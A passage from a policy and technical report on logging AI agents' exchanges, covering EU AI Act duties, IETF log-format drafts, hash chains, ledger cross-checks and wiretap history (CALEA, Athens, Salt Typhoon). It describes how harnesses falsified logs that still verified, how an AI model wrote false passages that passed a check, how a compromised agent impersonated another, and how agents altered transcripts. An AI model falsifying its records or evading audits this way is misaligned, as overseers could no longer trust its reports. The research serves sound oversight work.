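When agents from two companies exchange messages, each company is responsible only for its own high-risk system. The software company will usually control the screening agent's logs if it hosts the agent, and the employer usually will if it runs the agent on its own servers. If both control the logs, both have to keep them. The software company may also count as a deployer of a high-risk helper that it rents, and would then have to keep any of the helper's logs that it controls.

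None of the three articles requires the two companies to use a common identifier, exchange copies or check that their records agree. The companies could comply fully with Articles 19 and 26 and still each hold only half of the evidence, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did.

A model provider or cloud service may hold the only useful record, and the companies using the agent may then be able to argue that the logs aren't under their control. The amended Act keeps the rule that providers must retain only logs under their control, as the consolidated wording in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. Article 12 would still require the system to be able to record events, but a company might not have to keep the logs.

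Regulators will have more power to obtain records than METR had at OpenAI. The Omnibus lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, inspect premises, make companies keep any data it needs to check compliance, and order them to explain their systems. The office can also fine a company for an incomplete or misleading reply, so a company would risk a fine if it handed over records as incomplete as the first set of transcripts OpenAI gave METR.

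The AI Office mainly supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority would normally supervise a recruitment agent that runs on another company's model. An equality body investigating a rejected applicant's complaint can ask that authority for documentation, which the authority must obtain from the provider or deployer if necessary. The logs could then help show whether the helper's summary caused the rejection.

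### What the draft standards would add

European and international standards bodies are drafting two standards for logging AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 24970 as an international technical standard and EN 18229-1 as a European standard that ties the technical work to the Act. Companies don't have to follow either, but if the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

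Neither the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, nor the European one, EN 18229-1, was final in June 2026. Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that EN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. In Europe, EN 18229-1 is due to be published on May 30, 2027 and ISO/IEC 24970 on June 14, 2027. That would give companies about six months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

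The draft international standard *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (CEN, 2025) comes closer to covering traffic between agents than the Act does. It lists "interacting AI systems" among the possible sources of log data, with the handover of decisions as an example. A log entry can contain a message's content as well as its metadata. However, these passages describe only what a log can include, and the draft lets the company choose which events to log based on its risk assessment.

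The draft's requirement for a written justification may be more useful. Companies would have to document how they decide which events to log, what limits they accept for privacy or storage, and what happens when the log runs out of space. A provider that left out messages to helper agents would have to explain its choice, and an auditor could challenge the explanation even before anything went wrong.

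The draft also recommends giving each log entry a timestamp accurate enough for the type of event. The transcripts METR studied lacked such timestamps.

Errors feature prominently in the draft. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, lists error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps among the required information, along with times and component identifiers. The helper that misread parental leave would not have triggered a software error, because it delivered its summary successfully. The draft also includes a trigger for unwanted bias, but that helps only if the monitoring software detects the bias.

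CEN's draft *prEN 18229-1* has a stricter retention rule. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, companies would have to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. That could take much longer than six months, for example if an applicant learns only years later that an agent had rejected people like them.

Under the same draft, logs can contain less than a full transcript. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's operation to check that it matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. But its concept of an event is broad, covering changes in inputs from connected systems and even expected changes that don't happen, such as when a helper fails to reply.

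According to the introduction to the international draft, logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and interactions with other AI systems can change what is important. A fixed list of events to log is therefore likely to become outdated, especially for agents that can find new tools and partners on their own.

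The Omnibus also provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 12 and 26 but sets no deadline. The guidelines could settle whether logs should include the wording of messages. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the codes for bodies that certify AI systems, but this adds nothing to the logging duties.

### Proposals in the United States and China

Three proposals in the US Congress focus on the most advanced models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of these measures would require recording exchanges between agents, and none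 of the proposals is law. Evaluators inside a company could presumably ask for its logs, but these would contain only what the company had chosen to record.

China's economic planning agency has announced that the country will speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards could eventually include logging, but the announcement does not require companies to record what their agents send each other.

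## Proposed formats for agent logs and who can check them

Under the AI Act, companies largely decide what their agents' logs contain, and the Act requires neither a seal nor a second writer. In 2026 several engineers proposed more specific rules as Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless renewed, and the IETF has adopted neither of the two main proposals described below.

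Experiments published since September suggest that a log's format matters less than who writes it. Sealing a log against later changes adds little overhead, but a seal can't show that the record was true when it was written. To check that, an auditor needs a second account of the same events.

### A standard entry for an agent's log

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), first submitted in March and revised in August, proposes a single log format for all agents. Each entry has twelve required fields. Five identify the entry, the session, the agent, its software version and the time. Three give the type of action, its details and its outcome. One shows how thoroughly the agent's identity has been verified, and another shows whether the entry was written before, during or after the action. The last two link the entry to the one before it.

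The format allows the log to contain fingerprints of messages but not their text. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a different one. For the Lisbon booking, the log would record that the travel agent sent the airline a request at 14:02 and would include the request's fingerprint. If the airline had kept its copy, an auditor could compute the fingerprint of that copy and check whether it matched the one in the log. The auditor could not learn from the log that the traveller had set a limit of $600.

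A company that wants to keep the text has to store it in a separate system. This weakens the format as evidence in cases like the recruitment agent's, where the harm came from the wording of a helper's summary. If the company had deleted the summary, the log would prove only that a summary had existed.

Fingerprints also protect privacy less than they seem to. Although nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint to the text, anyone can compute the fingerprints of all the likely texts and look for a match, which is easy when the text is a yes-or-no answer or a price limit. Sharif accepts that fingerprints can count as personal data and requires companies to be able to delete such entries.

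The August version adds a rule that the system must record that it has authorised a high-risk agent to send a message, move money or delegate work before the agent does so, and must record the result afterwards. Sharif's reason is that a log written only afterwards can't prove that any check took place first. However, whoever writes the log also decides which records to label "before". An outside timestamping service could confirm the timing, but Sharif leaves that optional.

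The new version also covers who should write the log. An agent whose identity nobody has verified may write its own. For better-verified agents, the draft recommends a separate component, such as a gateway, but does not require one. Sharif argues that a separate component has no incentive to leave anything out, which is doubtful if the gateway belongs to the company running the agent. An appendix recommends that somebody other than the agent's operator, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor, hold an append-only copy. A compliance team usually works for the same company as the operator, so it would be a weak check.

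In AGTP-LOG, a competing draft that the IETF (2026) posted in May, the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own. Another competing draft, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), proposes packages of evidence for regulators to inspect.

### One record from each party

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) begins with an example of a booking that goes wrong. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To get a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

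In this design, each party records its own side of the communication. The user's software records prompts and approvals, the agent records its actions and the tasks it delegates, and each outside service records the requests it receives. Every message carries a shared identifier so an auditor can match the records later. In the Lisbon case, the auditor could see whether the price limit was lost between the traveller and the travel agent, or between the travel agent and the airline.

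Kühlewind and Birkholz want an auditing service, separate from the user, the agent and the tools, to sign the records. The service would also register them in a public or shared list that nobody can rewrite, so that no party could later deny that a record had existed. They also describe a cheaper option, in which each agent's operator keeps its own records and sends copies to the other party over their existing connection. This requires more trust in the operators, but the airline would at least have a copy of the travel company's records.

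The architecture would help least with exchanges inside one company, such as the travel agent's subtask, because the travel company would supply both sides of the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz also acknowledge that the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if everyone involved colludes.

The shared identifier is a privacy risk because services could use it to connect a person's activities. It would also reveal how large a task was and who had worked on it. The draft suggests replacing the identifier when a message crosses from one organisation to another, or encrypting it so that only an auditor can trace it. Either change would protect the person, but someone would have to keep the key that links the records.

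The proposal has some support in industry. Kühlewind works at Ericsson and Birkholz at Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute. In May, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session to set up a working group, with Birkholz and a Microsoft engineer as co-proponents (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind, 2026). The IETF declined on July 6, according to the request's history. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a revised architecture in September, still as an individual proposal.

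### How a hash chain works

Sharif's format seals the log with a hash chain, in which each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. Suppose the travel company's harness writes three entries. The fingerprints here are invented and have four characters instead of the format's 64.

| Entry | What the harness writes | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this whole entry |
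|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, asked airline for a fare | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:03, airline offered $580 | 7c1e | b402 |
| 3 | 14:07, paid $580 | b402 | 95da |

1. The harness writes entry 1, which has no predecessor.
2. It computes the fingerprint of entry 1, which is 7c1e, and copies it into entry 2.
3. It computes the fingerprint of entry 2, including the copied 7c1e, and puts the result, b402, into entry 3.

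An auditor checks the chain by recomputing every fingerprint. Suppose an employee changes the offer in entry 2 from $580 to $480. The fingerprint of entry 2 is now e9f1, but entry 3 still contains b402, so the auditor knows that someone has changed the log.

The employee could hide the change by putting e9f1 into entry 3 and recomputing everything after it. A program can do this quickly even for a long log. A chain therefore protects against tampering by its owner only if someone else holds a recent fingerprint, or if the entries carry signatures that the owner can't produce. The last entry is also vulnerable to tampering, because no later entry contains its fingerprint.

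Now suppose the agent really paid $680, but the harness wrote $580 in entry 3 from the start. The harness computes the fingerprint from the false entry, and every later entry builds on it. The auditor finds nothing wrong, because the check only tests whether the log is consistent with itself. Unalterable storage, which brokers use for their records, has the same weakness.

If a person exercises a legal right to have an entry erased, deleting it breaks the chain at the next entry. Sharif proposes leaving a placeholder that contains the original fingerprint, so that the auditor can accept the break. The placeholder also shows when and why the operator deleted the entry and what type of action the entry recorded. But the operator supplies the reason, and the auditor can no longer read the entry to check whether the reason was genuine.

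### False logs with valid seals

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to aider, a harness for coding agents, and made aider falsify its log while it ran. Aider left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14, and the hash chain verified in all 28.

They also used language models to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None kept one. Three kept a log that could only be added to, but the software wrote it itself, and the other 13 kept nothing of the kind. A model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that qualified, but no human checked the verdicts. Claude Code is missing because the examination covered only frameworks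 with public source code. A company may well add its own logging around any of these frameworks, but one that relies on the built-in log has to trust the software that wrote it.

Logs can also be wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model's reply contained several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one left gaps in the logs of 19 of the 28 runs in one set. The logs looked complete, and Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because they were keeping a separate record.

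### Whether a careful reader would notice

An auditor might try to catch a false log by reading it closely. Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, then gave the logs to three AI models and a panel of human volunteers. The models identified the software fault that the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when given only the finished code.

They were much worse at noticing changes. The researchers copied 115 logs and altered each copy in one place, by removing something, changing it or adding something that never happened. Each reader then judged originals and altered copies separately.

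| Reader | Altered logs it called altered | Clean logs it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude was the best at telling altered versions from originals, but it still missed about half of the alterations. Gemini caught more only by raising many false alarms. Dai and colleagues had refined the alterations until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not pick the altered one more often than chance, so less careful alterations would be easier to detect. A better model might notice more, but no reader could detect a false entry from the log alone if it fits everything around it.

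The models also overestimated how strong their evidence was. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and label where they came from. The share they labelled as supported by something other than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. In investigations like METR's, AI analysts read most of the transcripts. If they report an agent's account as established fact, the record will seem stronger than it is.

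### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a second record, which they call a ledger, that the harness could not write to. A harness has to send text to the model and act on the computer it is working on, so a separate process logged every request to the model, every reply, every program that started and every file that changed. A short program then compared the ledger with the harness's own log. Anything in the ledger but missing from the log was an omission, and any log entry without a match in the ledger had been invented or changed.

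The best-controlled test used 84 runs of three harnesses with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers set the comparison rules before the runs began, and the program checked one log at a time, as an auditor would. It caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of the unaltered logs, but those calls really were missing because SWE-agent tends to drop them.

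The program needed adjustment before it reached zero false alarms. In an earlier test on other logs, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exemptions planned in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs. Most of those 37 contained a final tool result that the harness had never sent back to the model, so the ledger's record of model traffic had no copy of it. With wider exemptions, the program flagged only one clean log. Auditors should expect similar false alarms when they first work with an unfamiliar harness.

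Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to write false passages that would pass the check. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the log succeeded, because the program checked only whether the model had ever written that sentence. A stricter version that counted each genuine sentence only once stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also wrongly flagged two of 21 clean logs from one harness.

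A harness can give false information to the model as well as to the auditor. In one experiment, the harness changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before sending it to the model, so the false result appeared in both the log and the recorded model traffic. The other half of the ledger had recorded that the test program ended with a failure. That record exposed all 11 runs in which there was a failure to hide, which a ledger of model traffic alone would have missed, and it raised no false alarms on 14 honest runs.

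The study used only small coding tasks that lasted seven minutes at most. Nobody has shown that the method works as well for agents that run for days or negotiate with agents from other companies.

The ledger's operator must also be honest. In the study, the researchers ran both the harness and the ledger, and a company that did the same could rewrite both. The researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and these matched the ledger exactly. This check is promising for exchanges inside one company, such as the travel agent's subtask, but it works only if a different company provides the model. In July 2026, OpenAI owned the model, the harness and the computers, so its copies could not have provided an independent check on the transcripts that agents had altered.

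### What a seal costs and what it leaves out

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) builds a more elaborate seal and measures its cost. Its program links entries in a hash chain, combines every hundred into a single fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint on a blockchain, a public record that no single party can rewrite. Anyone with an entry and a short proof can check the entry against the published fingerprint without trusting the company that made the entry.

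Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary text log. Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-fee network but $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. These costs depend on the currency's price and network fees, and most of the events tested were short and artificial. Sharif's own estimates of overhead are also low. A busy agent making 10,000 entries a day would produce at most about 7 gigabytes a year, and signing each entry would take around two milliseconds.

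The extra layers catch tampering that a hash chain alone misses. With only a hash chain, the checking program caught nine of ten edits and missed the one to the final entry. Grouping the entries let it catch that edit too. Published fingerprints were needed to catch an operator who shows one version of the log to a regulator and another to a court. Each version is consistent by itself, but only one can match the fingerprints.

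Bindschaedler and colleagues also limit what an auditor can read. The program encrypts the content of each event with a separate key, so a company can hand over three events out of a thousand and keep the rest private. If a court forced the company to surrender the key for a group, the court could read all hundred events in it.

But the program doesn't ensure that every event reaches the log. The paper explicitly excludes this from its goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, and the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The background programs that posted to the agents' message board in July could have bypassed such a recorder. The researchers suggest that special hardware could one day prove that a company was running an unmodified recorder, which would make it harder to bypass. For now, if a law required only "tamper-evident" logs, a company could comply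 for a few dollars with a log that omitted important events.

### A separate record with the wrong names

Having something other than the agent keep the log doesn't make it reliable if the new recorder accepts whatever name the agent gives. Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) tested this in a November study, *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, using Connexin, a system they had built for clinical research. In such a system, one agent might define which patients to study, another check drug doses and a third review the result. Each agent ran on its own network, and all messages went through a relay, which checked whether the sender was allowed to contact the receiver and wrote the log.

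The researchers acted as a compromised agent, called the worker, and tried twelve kinds of attack 100 times each. The relay stopped every attempt to bypass it or break its routing rules. But when the worker claimed to be the reviewer, the relay delivered the message and logged it under the reviewer's name in all 100 attempts, so an investigator would have blamed the reviewer for the worker's actions. The worker could also read messages meant for another part of the system without leaving a trace in the log, and mark them as handled. Connexin had passed all its own tests before the study because they checked only that it worked as designed.

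The repair took about 80 lines of code. Each agent received a secret token, and the relay identified senders by their tokens instead of the names in their messages. The new version blocked all the attacks and logged each forgery under the worker's real identity. Sending a short message through the relay now took about half a millisecond longer than sending it directly, up from 0.3 milliseconds longer before the repair.

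The test was small, with two agents, scripted attacks and no language model. It also assumed that the worker had only its own token. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials, and a relay would have logged their actions under the names of the credentials' owners. Secure tokens would make the record much more reliable, but it would still name the token's owner even if someone else's agent had used the token.

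### Who writes the second record, and who pays

A legal duty to record agent traffic would have to name a second writer, and the best candidate depends on the exchange.

| Possible second writer | What it can confirm | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other company, such as the airline | Messages that reached it | Anything inside the travel company |
| The model provider | What the harness sent the model, and the replies | Actions taken without the model, and false tool results |
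| An outside company running the gateway | Traffic through the gateway | Traffic that avoids it, and content under end-to-end encryption |
| An outside company monitoring the agent's computer | Programs that ran and files that changed | Much of what those programs sent and received |

For messages between companies, a law could require each side to keep its own record, include a shared identifier and verify who sent each message. This would cover the fare request and the payment in the Lisbon booking without a new institution. For exchanges inside one company, the model provider is the most convenient party to keep a second record. An independent record would be most valuable when an AI company runs agents on its own models, but someone else would have to keep it because the company is its own model provider.

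The law would also have to specify how much the second writer keeps. A full copy gives thieves another target, and some model providers would have to store conversations that they now promise not to keep. The second writer could instead keep only fingerprints, which would still reveal that a message had been changed or left out, but nobody could recover a missing message from them. Both parties would also have to compute fingerprints from exactly the same text, which is a good argument for a common format like Sharif's.

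Storage is probably a smaller expense than the labor of writing comparison rules for every log format, updating them when the software changes and investigating each mismatch. In the 84-run test and later runs under the same rules, the ledger needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked. The actual ledger took up 2.78 times as much space because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the ledger kept each version.

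The company running the agent should probably pay for the second writer, because it profits from the agent and decides how much traffic there is. But if it can also choose and dismiss the second writer, it will be tempted to hire one that asks few questions. METR felt a similar pressure even as an unpaid investigator. A regulator could reduce that pressure by approving the second writer and requiring the company to get the regulator's consent before replacing it. Where the model provider is the second writer, it will probably raise its prices to cover the cost, including for customers whose agents only do low-risk tasks such as booking flights, unless the law limits the duty to high-risk uses.

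## Telephone interception in the United States and its security costs

Since 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) has required US telephone companies to be able to tap a particular customer's calls when a court orders it. They don't have to record anyone else. Access by the authorities to particular people's communications under a legal order is called lawful interception.

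Critics have long warned that spies can also use interception equipment built for the police. In Greece, intruders used a mobile network's built-in interception functions in 2004 and 2005 to listen to the prime minister and about 100 other people. Investigators recovered and rebuilt the intruders' software. In a campaign disclosed in 2024, Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon reached the wiretap systems of American carriers. US officials have published only short statements about the campaign, so it is less clear than in the Greek case how much the interception systems contributed.

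### What carriers have to build

Police once tapped a phone by attaching a wire to the customer's line. Digital switches, the computers that connect calls, made this harder. Law enforcement agencies cited 183 instances of surveillance problems when they argued for a new law in 1994, according to a 2006 audit by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. Congress passed that law, known as CALEA, in October 1994.

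*Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), an order by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates carriers, lists the law's four requirements. A carrier must be able to intercept a given subscriber's communications and to supply the metadata it can reasonably obtain, such as the numbers at each end of a call. It must be able to deliver both to the government, and to do all this unobtrusively while protecting the communications of everyone the interception order doesn't cover. The police can't dictate how a carrier designs its network, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant.

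An officer takes a court order to the carrier, whose staff enter the target's number in the system. From then on, the switch sends a copy of each of the target's calls to a line that the police control. The police record the calls, and the carrier doesn't need to keep a recording.

In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to companies that run broadband networks and to internet telephone services that connect to ordinary phone numbers. It reasoned that these services were replacing a substantial part of the local telephone network. A federal appeals court upheld the extension in June 2006 (Congressional Research Service, *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, 2009). The U.S. Code still exempts "information services" and private networks. A travel company's agent would probably be exempt as an information service, and messages between the agent and its helper would probably be exempt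 as private network traffic. For the Lisbon booking, CALEA would therefore apply only to the broadband carrier that transports the messages.

That carrier could supply little of use, because a carrier must decrypt a communication only if it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it (47 U.S.C. 1002(b)(3)). A mobile company that encrypts the radio link between a phone and its tower has to hand over the call unencrypted. If the customer uses a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, the carrier hands over data it cannot read. The same would apply to the fare request, which the travel company's software encrypts before it reaches the carrier. Investigators would have to get the text from the travel company or the airline.

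### Who paid for the changes

Congress set aside $500 million to reimburse carriers for modifying equipment installed by January 1, 1995, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The law allowed but did not require the Attorney General to pay for changes to this older equipment, if money was available. Carriers generally had to pay for changes to newer equipment. The U.S. Code's *Payment of Costs of Telecommunications Carriers to Comply With Capability Requirements* lets a carrier ask the FCC to rule that compliance is not reasonably achievable, which can shift the cost to the government. Carriers had little reason to hurry while it was unclear who would pay.

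Most of the money went to switch manufacturers. *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004), by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, found that by April 2004 the FBI had paid or committed about $450 million to manufacturers but had no agreements with carriers to install the interception software at its priority locations. Two years later, the FBI estimated that the software was active on only 10% to 20% of landline switches, about 50% of mobile switches from before 1995, and 90% of later mobile switches, according to the Inspector General's office.

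The gap between old and new mobile switches suggests that interception is easier to include in new equipment than to add afterwards. A requirement to record agent traffic would probably cost less if it were imposed while the protocols were still changing, as MCP and A2A were in 2026. But buying the software was not enough, since most operators may leave a recording function switched off even after a law has funded it.

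### What wiretaps cost and how often encryption defeats them

Federal and state judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps that ended in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, published on June 30, 2026. That was 24% fewer than in 2024 and 58% fewer than in 2015. Much of the drop from 2024 came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a backlog of cases that year. The figures cover criminal investigations, not foreign intelligence surveillance.

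The average wiretap cost $92,963, based on the 804 orders for which officials reported costs. Wiretaps ran for 47 days on average, so the cost was roughly $2,000 a day. This covers installing and monitoring the tap, but not the earlier changes to the network. The most expensive wiretap, for a 90-day drug investigation in Michigan, cost $2.8 million. In a California murder case, investigators intercepted 298,626 messages in 90 days under a single order, or more than 3,000 a day. A busy AI agent could easily exceed 3,000 messages a day, and a law requiring full records of all agents would mean recording a similar volume for every agent in a company.

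Investigators encountered encryption in 525 of the wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486 of those. The true share is hard to calculate because prosecutors had filed no data for 329 of the authorised taps. Among state wiretaps alone, 229 involved encryption, up from seven in 2015. The Intercept (2016) used the 2015 figure to argue that the government was exaggerating the problem, but the newer count no longer supports that argument. The count may understate the problem, since investigators have little reason to seek an expensive tap on a service whose messages they expect to be unreadable.

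Officials call this "warrant-proof" encryption because a company that holds no key can't comply even with a valid court order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* explains. They argue for built-in access on the grounds that once a judge has allowed the police to listen, the choice of technology shouldn't stop them. They can also point out that, by the end of 2025, the wiretaps in the latest report had led to the arrest of 5,633 people and the conviction of 503 of them, though nobody can tell how many of those arrested the police would have caught without a wiretap.

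The system also benefits from separate federal and state wiretap laws that limit how the police can use the equipment. An original order lasts at most 30 days, and a judge has to approve each extension. The courts publish how many wiretaps there were, what crimes they concerned and what they cost. Nobody publishes comparable figures on how often companies or officials read the logs of AI agents.

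### How intruders tapped the Greek prime minister

The Greek case shows how someone can use lawful interception against the people it is supposed to protect. Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile company, used switches made by Ericsson. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstruct the attack from testimony to the Greek parliament and technical documents.

Ericsson's system had two parts. A component inside the switch copied calls to a second line and kept a list of actual taps. A separate management program, sold as an option, let the phone company's staff enter each court order and kept a list of authorised taps. An auditor could compare the two lists, and a tap without a matching order would almost certainly be illegal. Checking a harness's log against a second writer's log applies the same idea.

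Vodafone had not bought the management program, but a routine software upgrade in early 2003 still installed the copying component. The company's equipment could then tap any customer, and the company had no list of orders to check the taps against.

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed software on three of Vodafone's switches. The software started taps directly through the copying component and sent the calls to prepaid phones that the intruders controlled. The targets included the prime minister, several of his ministers, military officers and activists. The software hid the list of tapped numbers in its own part of the switch's memory. If an intruder typed six spaces after an ordinary command, the switch stopped logging and turned off the alarm that would have reported this.

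Technicians normally check a switch's software by computing a fingerprint of each part. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders had also altered this check to print the expected results. Such a check doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the computer that runs it.

On January 24, 2005, the intruders updated their software and accidentally broke the delivery of text messages from another phone company. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson's engineers looked through the copies that the switch regularly made of its own memory. They found the tapped numbers and later rebuilt about 6,500 lines of the intruders' code. From older copies they could work out who had called whom, when and for how long, but the copies didn't contain the conversations.

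Vodafone then lost much of the evidence. It removed the software on March 8, which warned the intruders before the police could trace their phones. The switches had kept their transaction logs for only five days, because storage space was limited and billing data took priority. In July, Vodafone upgraded two servers and wiped their access logs without keeping a backup. It also destroyed the visitors' books covering the January update after their six-month retention period ended. The Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million.

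No court has established who was responsible. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) reports that Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a CIA official in February 2015. A prosecutor later proposed putting him on trial, according to Statewatch's *Prosecutor wants US suspect to face trial for wiretapping*. *A Death in Athens* also reports that the US National Security Agency installed the taps for the Olympics with Greek approval and secretly turned them back on afterwards, but this account relies largely on an unnamed former intelligence official. The agency's former deputy director would neither confirm nor deny its involvement.

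The technical findings don't depend on who the intruders were. Spinellis notes in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin took the case as evidence that interception functions attract abuse. The intruders were skilled enough to rewrite parts of a telephone exchange, so they might have managed without such functions, but they would have had to write the call-copying code themselves. Vodafone's switches already contained that code, even though Vodafone had never ordered the full interception system.

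### What Salt Typhoon took from American carriers

The hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine US telecommunications companies. A White House official announced the ninth on December 27, 2024 (Fortune, 2024). According to the FCC, the hackers mostly exploited weaknesses that were already publicly known, some of which it called avoidable.

The government has confirmed that the hackers obtained information connected with wiretaps. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, announced that the hackers had copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" under court orders. The FBI (2025) repeated this in April and added that the hackers had stolen call records and a limited number of private communications.

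In December 2024, a senior FBI official told reporters that the hackers had accessed the systems carriers maintain under CALEA, but had not necessarily first got in through them. At two of the companies, the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving on to the wiretap systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024).

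At two companies, the evidence suggests that the hackers targeted the wiretap systems after they had already entered the network. This weakens the explanation that CALEA's requirements made the attack possible, which the privacy group EPIC described as "widely believed" in *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024). The FBI's public account doesn't establish whether the same happened at the other companies. Officials also haven't explained whether the hackers listened to calls using the carriers' own interception functions or some other method.

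| Claim about Salt Typhoon | Basis |
|---|---|
| The hackers accessed wiretap systems | Senior FBI official |
| They copied information covered by court orders | FBI and CISA statements |
| They entered two networks elsewhere before reaching the wiretap systems | Senior FBI official, citing forensic analysis |
| They targeted about 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump | Media reports |
| CALEA made the whole campaign possible | EPIC's account of a common belief |

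The wiretap systems made the break-in more damaging, even if the hackers did not get in through them. A foreign government could use a list of current wiretaps to learn which of its agents the FBI suspects. The official confirmed that CALEA systems handle some orders against foreign agents but declined to say which intelligence systems the hackers had reached.

Many of the breached carrier systems also lacked adequate logs of what their devices were doing, Nextgov/FCW reported. In December 2024, CISA's Jeff Greene said that officials still didn't know everything the hackers had done, so he couldn't be certain they were gone. The government's advice to carriers that month included keeping logs of network activity, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024).

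Earlier warnings had led to little action. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, revealed a 2022 report, commissioned by CISA, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks. CISA kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argued that publishing it would have given Congress time to pass mandatory security standards and prevent the attacks. He may be right about the standards in general, but two former officials said the hackers did not enter the networks through SS7, a decades-old signalling system that was one of the weaknesses in the report. One of them said the hackers used SS7 only for some early reconnaissance.

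Wiretap data can also leak from the law enforcement agencies that collect it. In March 2026, the FBI confirmed suspicious activity on its networks, but only a CNN report based on an unnamed source linked it to wiretaps, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI is probing ‘suspicious’ breach into bureau networks* (2026). A later notice to Congress confirmed that the affected system held data from electronic surveillance and personal details of people under investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The notice did not identify a culprit or specify what data the intruders might have taken. A regulator that collects agents' logs would need to protect its copies at least as well as the companies protect theirs.

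### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

The FCC responded to Salt Typhoon on January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration. It ruled that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. It said a carrier that failed to change default passwords, limit staff access or fix known weaknesses was unlikely to meet that duty. The FCC also proposed rules that would have required carriers to draw up plans for managing cybersecurity risks and certify them each year.

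On November 20, 2025, a new FCC majority voted 2–1 to withdraw both. Its main legal argument was that the relevant section of CALEA covers only interception on a carrier's "switching premises", so the section couldn't support duties for the whole network. The FCC also argued that interception means capturing a communication while it is being sent, and that the earlier ruling had wrongly extended to stored data. Finally, it argued that it could enforce CALEA only through formal rules, and that the ruling wasn't a formal rule.

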